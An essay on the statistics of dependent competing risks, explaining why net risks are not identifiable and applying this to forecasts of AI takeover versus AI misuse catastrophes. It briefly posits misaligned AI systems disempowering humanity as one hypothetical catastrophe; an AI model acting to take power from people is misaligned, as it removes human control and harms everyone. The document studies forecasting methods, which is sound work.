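# Non-identifiability of dependent competing risks and what it means for AI risk estimates

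## First failures and the meanings of "absent the other risk"

Competing risks are causes of failure where the first to occur prevents anyone from observing the others. The term belongs to survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until a failure, such as a patient's death or a machine's breakdown. Each member of a group fails at most once, and the record holds the date and cause. People often want to use this record to estimate how large one risk would be if the others were gone. For example, they may want to know how many smokers would die of lung cancer if heart disease did not kill so many of them first. In general, the record is not enough to determine this, however long it grows. The same problem affects forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) when someone asks how likely an AI takeover is "absent misuse", or how likely catastrophic misuse is "absent takeover".

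A patient who dies of a heart attack cannot have a stroke afterwards. *An Introduction to Competing Risks in Epidemiology* (Sørensen, Horváth-Puhó and Peacock, 2026) gives an example of this kind from Danish health registries. It follows 156,245 people who had a first blood clot in a vein between 1996 and 2021, and records heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths over the next ten years. Death from any other cause was the competing event, and 48% of the patients died that way during follow-up. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, the usual method when there is only one cause to consider, drops a patient from the calculation when she dies of, say, cancer, and uses the remaining patients to represent her from then on. It gives a ten-year cardiovascular risk of 30.7%. Counting only the cardiovascular events that came first gives an estimate of 23.5%.

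The 30.7% figure is too high as a forecast of how many of these patients would have heart attacks. Someone might still defend it as an estimate of how many would have them if none could die of cancer. It may be too high or too low for that purpose, because it depends on a guess that the people who died of cancer would otherwise have had heart attacks at the same rate as the people who lived on.

Engineers face the same problem with machines. Bedford and Meilijson (1995), in *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other*, consider a component that needs electricity from the public network. It may wear out, or it may stop because the network breaks down. Network breakdowns have little to do with wear, so the components that escape them show roughly how long the others would have lasted. Suppose instead that the competing cause is a maintenance crew that removes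 components before they fail. A competent crew removes the components that look worst, which would have failed sooner than the ones left in place. The logbooks in the two cases could be identical, yet the components would be much less durable in one case than in the other.

With AI, the "patient" is human civilisation. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) compares two catastrophes, both involving AI that outperforms people at virtually all intellectual work. In a takeover, misaligned systems (systems whose goals differ from those their designers intended) disempower humanity. In a misuse catastrophe, people subjugate everyone else using systems that follow their instructions. Misuse also covers catastrophes without conquest, such as the deliberate release of an engineered plague. Both catastrophes are existential unless stated otherwise, meaning that they kill humanity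 or permanently ruin its prospects. If either one happens, nobody will learn whether the other would have happened.

### Hazards, incidences and latent times

Many treatments start from the latent failure time of each cause, the time at which that cause would strike if no other struck first. If T is the latent time of takeover and M is that of misuse, an observer sees only the earlier of the two, X = min(T, M), and a label for the cause. Del Sole, Lijoi and Prünster (2026), in *Principled Estimation and Prediction with Competing Risks*, report a common complaint that this set-up assumes every patient would eventually die of every cause. Allowing latent times to be infinite removes that assumption. T should be allowed to be infinite because a takeover might never happen.

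The hazard is the rate at which failures of any kind arrive among those still intact. Suppose 90 worlds are intact when a year begins, and the year brings one takeover and two misuse catastrophes. The hazard that year is about 3 in 90. The cause-specific hazard, the rate at which a given cause strikes among those that no cause has yet struck, is about 1 in 90 for takeover and 2 in 90 for misuse. In symbols, with Δ a short stretch of time that shrinks to zero, the cause-specific hazard of takeover is

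h_T(t) = lim P(t ≤ X < t + Δ, takeover first | X ≥ t) / Δ,

and misuse has its own, h_M(t). They add up to the overall hazard h(t), and together they determine the probability that a world is still intact at time t:

S(t) = P(X > t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ [h_T(u) + h_M(u)] du).

Cumulative incidence is the probability that a given cause strikes by a given date and strikes first. For takeover it is

C_T(t) = P(X ≤ t, takeover first) = ∫₀ᵗ S(u) h_T(u) du.

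The S(u) inside the integral means that a takeover can occur at time u only if the world has survived until then. The cumulative incidence of takeover therefore depends on the hazard of misuse as well as the hazard of takeover. Sierra, McLean and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible and Extensible Framework for Benchmarking Competing Risks Survival Models*, illustrate this with an imaginary cancer drug that has no effect on cancer but raises the rate of fatal heart disease. Fewer patients live long enough to die of cancer, so the cumulative incidence of cancer death falls, which a careless reader would take as evidence that the drug works.

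Net risk, N_T(t) = P(T ≤ t), is the probability that a cause's latent failure time T falls by date t, whether or not another cause comes first. In *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, Tsiatis (1975) contrasts "net" probabilities with "crude" ones, which describe each cause when the other causes are also present. His crude functions give the chance of living to age t and dying of the cause later, whereas cumulative incidence gives the chance of dying of it by age t, but the two carry the same information.

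A quantity is identifiable if the distribution of the observable data determines it uniquely. If a quantity is not identifiable, several values fit the data equally well, even when the data are unlimited and free of error. Tsiatis proved that net risk is not identifiable without an assumption about how the latent times are related.

### One hundred worlds

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a forecaster considers 100 possible worlds equally likely. By some fixed date, a takeover has happened first in 10 of them, a misuse catastrophe has happened first in 20, and neither has happened in 70. What is the risk of takeover absent misuse?

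One answer is 10%, the share of worlds in which takeover comes first. "Absent misuse" then means little more than "leaving the misuse cases out of the count". Dividing a total risk among causes requires shares that do not overlap, and the risks of each cause happening first meet that requirement. The 2023 forum post *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* puts existential risk from artificial general intelligence at about 12%, assigns 6% to loss of control, and subtracts to get 6% for everything else. This subtraction would go wrong with net risks, because a world in which both latent times fall before the date would be counted twice. But a cause's share of the total is a poor measure of how dangerous that cause is in itself. Van Baardewijk, Garmo and colleagues (2013), in *Generic solution of the heterogeneity-induced competing risk problem in survival analysis*,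 point out that a small cumulative incidence may mean that the event is unlikely, or that something else usually happens first.

A second forecaster treats "absent misuse" as a condition and excludes the 20 worlds in which misuse came first. Of the remaining 80, 10 have a takeover, so the answer is 12.5%. Cabarrou, Dalenc and colleagues (2018), in *Focus on an infrequently used quantity in the context of competing risks*, call this the conditional probability function, credit it to Pepe and Mori, and advise reading it alongside the cumulative incidence. It is the right number for someone who has reached the date, knows that no misuse catastrophe has occurred, and has heard nothing about takeover. But we can't learn from it what would have happened in the 20 excluded worlds if nobody had misused AI in them.

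The net risk calculation keeps those 20 worlds, where misuse came first. Takeover's latent time falls before the date in the 10 worlds where takeover came first, and does not in the 70 where nothing happened. In the other 20, it may or may not. Among cases where the rival cause struck first, the missing fraction q is the share in which the cause of interest would also have struck by the same date. The net risk of takeover is then 10% + q × 20%. If takeover would have happened by the date in 5 of the 20 worlds, q is 25% and the net risk is 15%. The net risk matches the 12.5% of the conditional reading only if q is also 12.5%, which would mean the worlds where misuse came first were exactly as prone to takeover as the other 80, and there is no particular reason to expect that.

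Policymakers usually mean the risk under an intervention, which is the probability of one catastrophe if a stated policy prevented the other. Suppose governments stop misuse by confining the most capable models to a few guarded laboratories. This policy would change who builds AI, how fast and with what checks, so it could change the latent time of takeover in any of the 100 worlds, including the 10 where takeover came first. The probability of takeover might then be 4% or 25%, and we can't tell which from the counts. Another policy that prevented misuse just as well, such as better defences against engineered viruses, might leave takeover almost unaffected. Net risk is the special case where the intervention removes misuse and leaves every takeover date unchanged. Van Baardewijk and colleagues concede that such an intervention may not exist in medicine, because two diseases can share biochemical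 pathways in a way that makes it impossible to switch off only one of them.

The same reasoning applies to "misuse absent takeover", which also has four meanings. It has its own missing fraction, q′, for the 10 worlds where takeover happened first.

| Reading | Takeover absent misuse | Misuse absent takeover | Do the counts give it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| This cause comes first | 10% | 20% | Yes |
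| This cause, given that the other did not come first | 10 of 80, or 12.5% | 20 of 90, or 22.2% | Yes |
| Net risk | 10% + q × 20% | 20% + q′ × 10% | Only with q or q′ |
| Risk under an intervention | Depends on the policy | Depends on the policy | No |

### The missing fraction

The formula for net risk holds for any two causes and any date, provided that they never strike at the same instant. Takeover's latent time can fall before the date t in two ways. Either T comes before M, in which case takeover strikes first and the probability is C_T(t), or M comes before T. In that second case M < T ≤ t, so misuse has also struck by the date and has struck first. The probability that misuse strikes first by t is C_M(t), and among those cases the share with T ≤ t is q, by definition. Hence

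N_T(t) = C_T(t) + q(t) × C_M(t), where q(t) = P(T ≤ t | M ≤ t, M < T).

Net risk equals the cause's own cumulative incidence plus q times the rival's. The fraction q depends on the date, since a later date gives more time for a takeover to have followed. Bedford and Meilijson write the product of q and the rival's incidence as a single quantity, the difference between a cause's net probability and the part of it that appears as first failures.

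Their toy example records ten lifetimes. Five ended in an observed failure, at times 2, 4.5, 5, 7.5 and 7.8. The other five were cut short for a different reason, at 1, 1.5, 3.1, 4.2 and 6.1. By time 5, three failures had been observed and four lifetimes had been cut short. We know only that each of those four would have failed at some time after it was cut short. If q is the fraction of them that would have failed by time 5, then 3 + 4q of the ten would have failed by then without interruption, but the recorded times do not give q.

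A longer list of first failures would not determine q either, because each entry records only a date and a cause, and q depends on what would have come second. The net risk of takeover is 10% if no takeover was coming in any of the 20 worlds where misuse struck first, and 30% if one was coming in all of them, but the record is the same either way. With a million worlds instead of 100, we could estimate the 20% share of misuse-first worlds very precisely, but we still wouldn't know whether or when a takeover would have followed in those 200,000 worlds.

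Anyone who reports a net risk has therefore assumed some value of q, knowingly or not. In the Danish data, the Kaplan–Meier figure of 30.7%, read as a net risk, exceeds the cumulative incidence by 7.2 percentage points, and 48% of the patients died of other causes. Dividing 7.2 by 48 gives a q of about 15%. (The true implied value is somewhat lower, because with complete follow-up more than 48% would have died of other causes within the ten years.) Nobody observed this value. It comes from assuming that the patients who died of other causes would have had the same later risk as those who survived.

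### What an observer could count

The cause-specific hazards and the cumulative incidences are observable in principle. *Semiparametric regression on cumulative incidence function with interval-censored competing risks data* describes them as the basic quantities that observed data identify. The conditional reading is also observable, because it is a ratio of counts, 10 over 80. Net risk is not observable, because it depends on q. The risk under an intervention would become observable if somebody carried out the policy and recorded what happened, but it cannot be obtained from a record of worlds without the policy.

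To estimate the takeover hazard, a statistician can legitimately treat a world lost to misuse as one that dropped out of the study. *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data* (2025) proves that this works, but warns that it does not support a "what if?" interpretation. The estimated hazard describes worlds where neither catastrophe has happened yet. Converting it into a probability of takeover in a world without misuse requires a further assumption about the worlds that dropped out.

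For civilisation, the frequencies of first failures can be observed only in principle. Denmark has hundreds of thousands of patients, but there is only one human history, so the 10, 20 and 70 worlds out of 100 stand for a forecaster's degrees of belief. First-failure risk and net risk still differ. A forecast that takeover will come first by a given date is a claim about what will happen, and events can confirm or refute it. A forecast of net risk also makes a claim about what would have happened if another catastrophe had not come first.

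### Terminal catastrophes and smaller disasters

A first catastrophe keeps a later one from being counted only if it is severe enough. If an engineered plague kills everyone, nobody is left for misaligned AI to disempower, so a takeover that would have happened ten years later can never be observed. A permanent dictatorship built on obedient AI is less clear-cut because people and AI systems both survive it, and a later generation of systems might well turn on the dictator. But humanity would already have lost its prospects, which it can lose only once. Someone counting existential catastrophes would therefore attribute the loss to misuse and leave out the later takeover, even if people were alive to see it.

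A takeover could still be observed after a smaller misuse disaster. Suppose that criminals use AI to shut down a country's hospitals and power stations, and thousands of people die. If a takeover follows eight years later, people will be able to observe both events and their order. Epidemiologists call these semi-competing risks, which Sørensen and colleagues define as a pair of events where one can preclude the other but not the reverse. For example, death prevents a later stroke, but a patient who survives a stroke can still die later. Similarly, an existential takeover would prevent people from observing any smaller misuse disasters after it.

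If the misuse in the 20 worlds had been survivable in this way, an observer could wait until the date and count how many of them went on to have a takeover. Unlike q, this count could be observed, but it would not quite measure q, because a disaster changes what happens afterward. Governments might restrict AI development, or they might be too weakened to police it. The net risk concerns takeovers in worlds where the misuse never happened.

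## The theorem of Cox and Tsiatis

People were calculating risks "with the other cause removed" long before anyone asked whether the data allowed it. Daniel Bernoulli wanted to know how a life table would change if inoculation abolished smallpox. *On the Mathematics of Competing Risks* (Birnbaum, 1979) reconstructs his argument, which appeared in the French Academy of Sciences' volume for 1760. Bernoulli started from a life table that Edmond Halley had compiled from Breslau's records. He assumed that each year smallpox attacked one in eight people who had not yet had it, and killed one in eight of those it attacked. He used these rates to estimate the number of smallpox deaths at each age, then removed those deaths from the table. In the original table, 598 of 1,300 newborns reached the age of 20. Bernoulli calculated that 678 would reach it without smallpox.

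To get the figure of 678, Bernoulli assumed that people saved from smallpox would die of other causes at the same rate as everyone else their age. If the children who died of smallpox were weaker than average, some of them would soon have died of something else, and 678 is too high. In terms of latent times, he assumed that the time of death from smallpox and the time of death from other causes were independent, so that knowing one would not help predict the other.

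Actuaries continued to assume independence even when they had reason to doubt it. Birnbaum gives the example of an insurance policy on a married couple that pays out at the first death. The right premium depends on how the two lifetimes are related, but actuaries priced such policies as if they were unrelated, even though a couple share a home and its dangers. In 1963 Simeon Berman showed that if the latent times are independent, a complete record of first failures determines every net risk.

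That left open what the record determines without assuming independence. The British statistician David Cox raised the problem for two causes in 1959, and the notes *Heckman and Honoré (1989)* also cite a 1962 work of his. Tsiatis proved the general result, for any number of causes, in 1975 as part of his doctoral work at Berkeley. He acknowledged that David Rose had presented apparently similar results at a statistics meeting the previous August. Heckman and Taber give what is now the standard statement in *Econometric mixture models and more general models for unobservables in duration analysis*: for any joint distribution of latent failure times, there is another with independent times that produces exactly the same record of first failures.

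### From latent times to the record

Tsiatis's first theorem shows how the latent times determine the record. Two causes are enough to see how it works. Let

G(t, m) = P(T > t, M > m)

be the probability that takeover's latent time falls after t and misuse's falls after m. This function describes the two latent times completely, including any relation between them. Setting m to zero leaves takeover on its own, so the net risk of takeover is N_T(t) = 1 − G(t, 0). Tsiatis assumed that G is smooth, with continuous partial derivatives.

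Now take a short stretch of time from t to t + Δ, and a slightly longer stretch ε. A takeover certainly comes first during the short stretch if T falls within it and M falls after t + ε. It can come first during the short stretch only if T falls within it and M falls after t. The probability we want therefore lies between two others:

G(t, t + ε) − G(t + Δ, t + ε) ≤ P(t < T ≤ t + Δ, T < M) ≤ G(t, t) − G(t + Δ, t).

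Divide everything by Δ and let Δ shrink to zero. The middle term becomes C_T′(t), the rate at which the cumulative incidence of takeover is growing. The outer terms become slopes of G in its first argument, with a minus sign. Write G₁ for that slope. Then

−G₁(t, t + ε) ≤ C_T′(t) ≤ −G₁(t, t).

Finally let ε shrink to zero. Because the slope is continuous, the left side approaches the right side, and C_T′(t) = −G₁(t, t). The same argument works for misuse, using the slope in the second argument. A world is intact at t exactly when both latent times fall later, so S(t) = G(t, t), and the cause-specific hazard of takeover is

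h_T(t) = −G₁(t, t) / G(t, t).

This proves that the joint distribution determines the whole record. It also shows why the record does not determine net risk. G is a surface over a plane, with takeover's latent time on one axis and misuse's on the other. The record depends only on G's values and slopes along the diagonal, where the two times are equal. Net risk depends on G along the edges, where one of the times is zero. Many different surfaces have the same values and slopes along the diagonal but differ at the edges.

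### The independent twin

Tsiatis's second theorem starts from the record and builds an independent pair of latent times that reproduces it. Take any set of cause-specific hazards, h_T and h_M, without asking what produced them. Treat each one as if it were the hazard of a cause acting alone, which gives two survival functions:

A_T(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h_T(u) du) and A_M(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h_M(u) du).

Let T\* and M\* be independent latent times with survival functions A_T and A_M. Their joint survival function is G\*(t, m) = A_T(t) × A_M(m).

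We can check the record of this invented pair with the first theorem. Along the diagonal,

G\*(t, t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ [h_T(u) + h_M(u)] du) = S(t),

so the invented worlds stay intact exactly as often as the real ones. The rate at which takeovers come first is

−G\*₁(t, t) = h_T(t) × A_T(t) × A_M(t) = h_T(t) × S(t) = C_T′(t),

which is also the real rate. Misuse works the same way, and the proof is complete. Whatever the true relation between the causes, an independent pair yields the same dates and the same labels with the same frequencies.

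Lindqvist (2006), in *Competing Risks*, points out that only one pair of independent latent times fits the record. When the latent times are independent, the cause-specific hazard of takeover equals the hazard of T\* on its own, so the record determines the hazard of T\*. If the takeover hazard falls toward zero over time, A_T may level off above zero, in which case T\* is infinite in some worlds and takeover never happens in them.

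For the 100 worlds, the net risk calculated under independence depends on when the catastrophes happen as well as on how many there are. Suppose the misuse hazard is always twice the takeover hazard, which fits the counts of 20 and 10. Then A_T is the cube root of S. With 70 worlds intact at the date, A_T is about 0.888, so the net risk is 11.2% for takeover and 21.2% for misuse. The takeover figure would be 12.5% (10 out of 80) if all the misuse catastrophes came before the earliest takeover, and 10% if all the takeovers came before the earliest misuse catastrophe. A forecaster who assumes independence and knows the dates therefore gets a single number, which with proportional hazards corresponds to a missing fraction q of about 6%.

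### Why infinitely many distributions fit

The independent twin gives one alternative to the true joint distribution, or none if the true latent times are independent. Tsiatis made the stronger claim that infinitely many joint distributions fit any record, and a simple construction shows why he was right.

In each world where misuse came first, the record gives the date of the misuse, and we can assign takeover any later date or none. We can do the same for misuse in each world where takeover came first. These choices can't change the record, because they concern only the catastrophe that would have come second. For example, takeover could follow within a day in some share q of the misuse-first worlds and never occur in the rest. Each value of q from 0 to 1 gives a different joint distribution but the same record.

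In *A Characterization of Marginal Distributions of (Possibly Dependent) Lifetime Variables*, Bedford and Meilijson (1997) worked out exactly which curves of net risk over time can fit a given record. The gap between the net risk of takeover and its cumulative incidence equals q times the cumulative incidence of misuse. This gap can never shrink over time, since a takeover that would have happened by 2040 would also have happened by 2050. It also cannot exceed the cumulative incidence of misuse, as Peterson's bounds already showed. For any curve that meets these two requirements, and a technical condition on how the gap may touch that limit, there are latent times that produce both the curve and the record.

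Their proof constructs the latent times by matching two lists. One contains the misuse-first worlds in order of misuse date, and the other contains the later takeover dates that the chosen curve requires, also in order. The proof matches the first world with the first date, the second with the second, and so on. Because the gap stays within its limit, each takeover date falls after the misuse date matched with it. The net-risk curve for misuse can be chosen separately, and Bedford and Meilijson point out that neither choice restricts the other. Given the record, then, learning the true net risk of takeover would not narrow the possible net risks of misuse.

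Even knowing both net risks would not determine the joint distribution of the latent times. Rose's example, which Birnbaum describes, begins with two independent latent times, each spread evenly over a year. In the cases where cause 1 strikes in the first 40% of the year and cause 2 would have struck in the last 40%, we can re-pair the dates so that the earlier half of the cause 1 dates go with the earlier half of the cause 2 dates, and the later half with the later half. Cause 1 still comes first in all of these cases, on the same dates as before, so the record does not change. Each cause also keeps the same set of dates overall, so neither net risk changes. The 40% could be any share up to half the year, so infinitely many joint distributions fit the same record and net risks, even when the starting pair is independent.

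Schwarz, Jongbloed and Van Keilegom (2012), in *On the identifiability of copulas in bivariate competing risks models*, use a similar rearrangement, moving probability within regions away from the diagonal. They trace the point to Martin Crowder, who in 1991 wrote of an "identifiability crisis" in competing risks. Someone who only wants to know the risk of takeover absent misuse doesn't need to know the pairing. The freedom that Bedford and Meilijson found matters more because it affects the net risk itself.

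### A worked example

Tsiatis illustrated the size of the possible error with two invented causes of death. Their joint survival function is

H(t₁, t₂) = exp(−λt₁ − μt₂ − δt₁t₂).

Setting t₂ to zero gives the true net survival from cause 1, exp(−λt₁). The true net survival from cause 2 is exp(−μt₂). Neither depends on δ, which controls only how the two latent times are related.

The cause-specific hazards, however, are λ + δt and μ + δt by the first theorem, and both rise with age. An analyst who assumes independence treats λ + δt as the hazard of cause 1 acting alone and calculates a net survival of exp(−λt − δt²/2). The results for λ = 0.1, μ = 0.2 and δ = 0.02 are as follows.

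| Age | Cause 1, true | Cause 1, assuming independence | Cause 2, true | Cause 2, assuming independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 15 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

If cause 1 were the only danger, 37% of subjects would be alive at age 10, but the independence calculation gives 14%. The analyst's record is perfect and the arithmetic is correct. The error comes entirely from the missing fraction, which is the share of subjects killed by cause 2 by age 10 that cause 1 would also have killed by that age. The true share is 42%, while independence implies 79%.

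Tsiatis also plotted curves for δ = 0.1, and these need a correction. The joint density of the two latent times is

[(λ + δt₂)(μ + δt₁) − δ] × H(t₁, t₂),

and a density cannot be negative. When both times are close to zero it is close to λμ − δ, so δ can be no larger than λμ. Birnbaum attaches a limit of this kind when he restates the example. Here λμ is 0.02. The smaller value of δ is therefore the largest that the formula allows, and at δ = 0.1 the density near zero would be −0.08. The more dramatic curves in Tsiatis's figure describe no possible population. His theorems do not rely on them, and the valid curves already show a large error.

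### Which way the assumption errs

In the example, assuming independence overstates the risk from each cause because it applies the rate among subjects still under observation to everyone. The cause-specific hazard of cause 1 is its rate among subjects that have so far escaped both causes. Its net hazard is the rate among everyone whom cause 1 would not yet have struck, including those already lost to cause 2. Lindqvist gives these hazards for this model as λ + δt and λ, respectively. At age 10 they are 0.3 and 0.1, so the subjects still under observation are three times as prone to cause 1 as the whole group would be if cause 2 were removed.

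This is negative dependence, in which cases that escape one cause for a long time tend to be more exposed to the other. Under positive dependence, the cases that escape one cause are also safer from the other. The survivors' hazard is then too low to represent the cases already lost, and assuming independence understates the net risk. Strictly, the same hazard has to be the higher of the two throughout the period, which a positive correlation between the latent times over the whole period doesn't guarantee.

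The maintenance crew that removes the worst-looking components creates positive dependence, so an engineer who assumes independence will overestimate the design's durability. The Danish figure of 30.7% for cardiovascular risk could likewise be too low. If the patients who died of cancer and other causes had weaker hearts than the survivors, the risk without those other deaths would have been above 30.7%.

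Positive dependence can arise in the 100 worlds without any direct link between the two catastrophes. Suppose 40 of the worlds are fragile, perhaps because their governments are weak, and the other 60 are safe from both takeover and misuse. Within the fragile worlds the two latent times are independent, and the misuse hazard is again twice the takeover hazard. All 30 catastrophes happen in these 40 worlds, so a quarter of the fragile worlds remain intact. The cube root of 0.25 is about 0.63, so without misuse, takeover would have struck 37% of the fragile worlds, or 14.8 of the 100. The net risk of takeover is therefore 14.8%, but the independence calculation gives 11.2%, because the record can have the same catastrophes on the same dates as the earlier one. The calculation is too low because it treats the worlds lost to misuse as a mixture of fragile and safe worlds, when all of them were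 fragile.

Now suppose the opposite, that each world is vulnerable to only one of the two catastrophes. Then none of the 20 misuse-first worlds would have had a takeover, the net risk is 10%, and assuming independence overstates it by 1.2 percentage points. The overstatement could hardly be larger, because 10% is the lowest net risk consistent with the record. The highest is 30%, almost 19 points above the estimate under independence. The range is this lopsided when most cases survive both causes. Independence then implies that few of the worlds lost to misuse would later have had a takeover, since each would have faced only an ordinary, low risk in the time that remained. In Tsiatis's example, fewer than 1% of subjects survive to age 10, and assuming independence can overstate the risk by much more.

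Reliability engineers can face an even more one-sided version. In a case that Lindqvist adapts from Bedford and Meilijson, a component's cause-specific hazards are both constant, and the engineer assumes that its failure rate without the competing cause would be constant too. That rate cannot be lower than the observed hazard of failure, because components already fail at that rate at the start, before any have been lost to the other cause. It can take any value from that hazard up to, but not including, the sum of the two hazards. Assuming independence gives the lowest value in this range, so any error underestimates the failure rate.

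### What a good fit and more data can show

Tsiatis complained that researchers who assumed independence often ended their studies by expressing satisfaction at how well the calculated frequencies of first failures matched the observed ones. His second theorem shows that a good match is no evidence of independence, because an independent model with suitable hazards can reproduce any record, including records from strongly dependent causes. A bad match is no evidence of dependence either, since it shows only that the analyst chose the wrong hazards or had too little data to estimate them. Heckman and Taber report that the theorem nevertheless led many researchers to work with independent risks. This is understandable as a convenience, since the assumption gives a definite answer and no record can contradict it, but the same is true of many other assumptions that give different answers.

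More data of the same kind would not identify the joint distribution either, since Birnbaum already poses the problem for a practically unlimited number of observations. To choose among the possible joint distributions, the analyst needs information from outside the record, such as a known form of dependence or suitable measurements on each case.

Non-identifiability also arises outside the latent-time model, which some statisticians distrust. Clifford (1977), in *Nonidentifiability in stochastic models of illness and death*, considered experiments where researchers find out whether an animal has a disease only when it dies or when they kill it for examination. In his model, animals move from health to illness to death, without latent failure times. He showed that the data do not determine how long an animal that catches the disease at a given age can expect to live, because the experimenter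 never sees when a living animal falls ill. He also constructed an example with two populations that would look alike to the experimenter.

The theorem does not affect the cumulative incidences or cause-specific hazards. Birnbaum shows that the probability of escaping every cause up to a given date can also be calculated from the record without assuming independence. In the 100 worlds, the total risk is therefore 30% regardless of how the two catastrophes are related.

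To estimate net risks, Tsiatis thought researchers would have to study how the causes of death interact. He quoted the biostatistician Chin Long Chiang's question of whether people with arteriosclerotic heart disease are more likely to die of pneumonia than people without a heart condition. Researchers cannot answer this from dates and causes of death alone, but doctors can examine living patients to find out who has heart disease and then see which patients die of pneumonia.

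## Keeping to observable risks, or specifying how a cause is removed

Comparing pneumonia deaths among patients with and without heart disease does not require latent failure times. Prentice, Kalbfleisch and Peterson, with three other statisticians, proposed studying the links between causes in this way in *The Analysis of Failure Times in the Presence of Competing Risks* (1978). They criticised latent failure times for relying on unwarranted assumptions, lacking a physical interpretation and not being identifiable. They preferred cause-specific hazards, which they showed to be the basic quantities that can be estimated from competing-risks data. They also argued that a question about the failure rate after another cause is removed is "not well posed until a mechanism for cause removal is specified".

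Statisticians have responded to this argument in two ways, neither of which accepts net risk as it stands. Some report hazards and cumulative incidences and decline to estimate what would happen if a cause were removed. Others estimate this only after describing an intervention that removes the cause.

### Describing failures without latent times

In *Competing risks as a multi-state model*, Andersen, Abildstrom and Rosthøj (2002) treat each person as starting in the state "alive" and moving at most once to another state, such as "dead from cancer" or "dead from heart disease". The cause-specific hazards are the rates of these moves. The model does not include the date on which someone who died of cancer would otherwise have died of heart disease.

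A computer could generate the 100 worlds on this basis. At each moment, the overall hazard gives the chance that a catastrophe happens. If one does, and the misuse hazard is twice the takeover hazard, the program makes it a misuse catastrophe with probability two-thirds and a takeover with probability one-third. Over many runs, this produces the right proportions of 10, 20 and 70, with the right dates, without storing a date for the catastrophe that didn't happen. *Understanding competing risks*, a guide to simulating such data, recommends working from the hazards. According to the guide, independent latent times would also produce data of the right kind, but there is no advantage in assuming them.

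There is therefore a strong case for doing without latent times, which add nothing to the description of any possible record and are hard to define. Suppose a man dies in a car crash at 50. When he would otherwise have died of cancer may depend on how the crash was avoided. He might have avoided it by drinking less, which would also have lowered his risk of several cancers, or the other driver might have braked in time, which would not. A reader commenting on Paul Allison's article for Statistical Horizons, a statistics training company, points out that each latent time belongs to its own imaginary world, where every other risk has been eliminated. The reader wonders what it would mean for two dates from different worlds to have a joint distribution.

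Removing one cause may also change the others. *Long-term survival of cancer patients compared to heart failure and stroke* identifies smoking as a prominent risk factor shared by heart disease, stroke and various cancers. If a country got rid of heart disease by ending smoking, fewer people would get cancer. If it did so with better surgery, smokers would survive their heart disease and many would live long enough to get cancer. "The risk of cancer without heart disease" would differ between the two cases.

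In *Interpretability and importance of functionals in competing risks and multistate models*, Andersen and Keiding (2012) warn that a quantity can be mathematically well defined and still have little practical meaning. Andersen and colleagues had similarly argued earlier that when a Kaplan–Meier calculation treats deaths from other causes as dropouts, its result is not the probability of any event in the population that supplied the data, because everyone in that population faces all the causes.

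Researchers can still learn a good deal within these limits. Andersen and colleagues followed 5,983 Danish patients who left hospital alive after a heart attack. At a given age, men had a 34% higher rate of sudden cardiovascular death than women, but the rate of other cardiovascular deaths did not clearly differ. In *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis*, Plečko (2026) set out a method for explaining differences in survival between groups of patients. He uses cumulative incidence when there are several competing events, because the latent times may have unobserved common causes.

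An AI forecaster who took this approach would report a 10% chance that takeover comes first, a 20% chance that misuse comes first, and perhaps how each hazard changes from year to year. If asked for the risk of takeover without misuse, the forecaster would say that the question has no answer yet.

### Planners' questions about removal

However, policymakers have good reasons to ask the question. Actuaries calculate "cause-deleted" life expectancies, the subject of *Life expectancy improvement for multiple cure distributions*, to find out how much longer people would live if medicine cured a disease. *Cancer outcomes research* calls the cumulative incidence of breast cancer a "real-world" probability and the net risk a "hypothetical world" one. A hospital deciding how many breast cancer patients to prepare for needs the real-world figure, but a government about to spend heavily on preventing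 AI misuse will want to know how much risk of AI takeover would remain if it succeeded.

Andersen and colleagues call the question of what would happen if a cause were removed interesting, but say it can't be answered without unverifiable assumptions. They accept hypothetical scenarios as a kind of sensitivity analysis. For example, an analyst might halve cardiovascular mortality between the ages of 40 and 60, keep all other rates the same, and calculate the new life expectancy.

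For example, suppose we halve the misuse hazard in the 100 worlds and leave the takeover hazard unchanged. If the misuse hazard was always twice the takeover hazard, the two are now equal. The chance that takeover comes first rises from 10% to 10.6%, and the chance that misuse comes first falls from 20% to 10.6%.

This calculation assumes that the takeover hazard among intact worlds would stay the same, but that hazard could change even if the policy has no effect on AI systems. Suppose again that all the catastrophes happen in 40 fragile worlds, within which the two latent times are independent. Halving the misuse hazard in those worlds leaves more of them intact and exposed to takeover, so takeover comes first in 12.1% of all worlds. The original record would be identical in the two cases, so it isn't enough to determine the effect of even a partial reduction in misuse.

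Prentice and colleagues thought that researchers could sometimes extrapolate sensibly from the available data once someone had specified how a cause would be removed. Researchers can then investigate that mechanism's other effects, such as whether a heart drug also affects cancer.

### Total and direct effects in a cancer trial

*A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* (Young, Stensrud and colleagues, 2018) restates the older quantities as answers to questions about interventions. Its example is a trial that randomly assigned men with prostate cancer to placebo or to diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen. DES suppresses testosterone, which should slow the cancer, but it is thought to cause more cardiovascular deaths by increasing the production of clotting factors. Among the 125 men on a high dose, 26 died of prostate cancer and 63 of other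 causes. Among the 127 on placebo, 35 died of prostate cancer and 54 of other causes.

The total effect of a treatment is the change it causes in cumulative incidence. If C₁(t) is the chance of dying of prostate cancer by time t when everyone takes DES, and C₀(t) is the chance when everyone takes placebo, the total effect is C₁(t) − C₀(t). After adjusting for differences between the groups, Young and colleagues estimated that DES lowered the five-year risk of dying of prostate cancer by 7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from an 18-point reduction to a 5-point increase.

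Estimating a total effect requires few assumptions. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable, so if nobody leaves the trial early, researchers can compare the proportions who died of prostate cancer without knowing how the causes of death are related. But the result can mislead, as it would for the imaginary drug that reduces cancer deaths only by causing fatal heart disease. Young and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting the effect on other deaths. In the real trial, the estimate was a 12-point increase, with an interval from a 1-point reduction to a 23-point increase.

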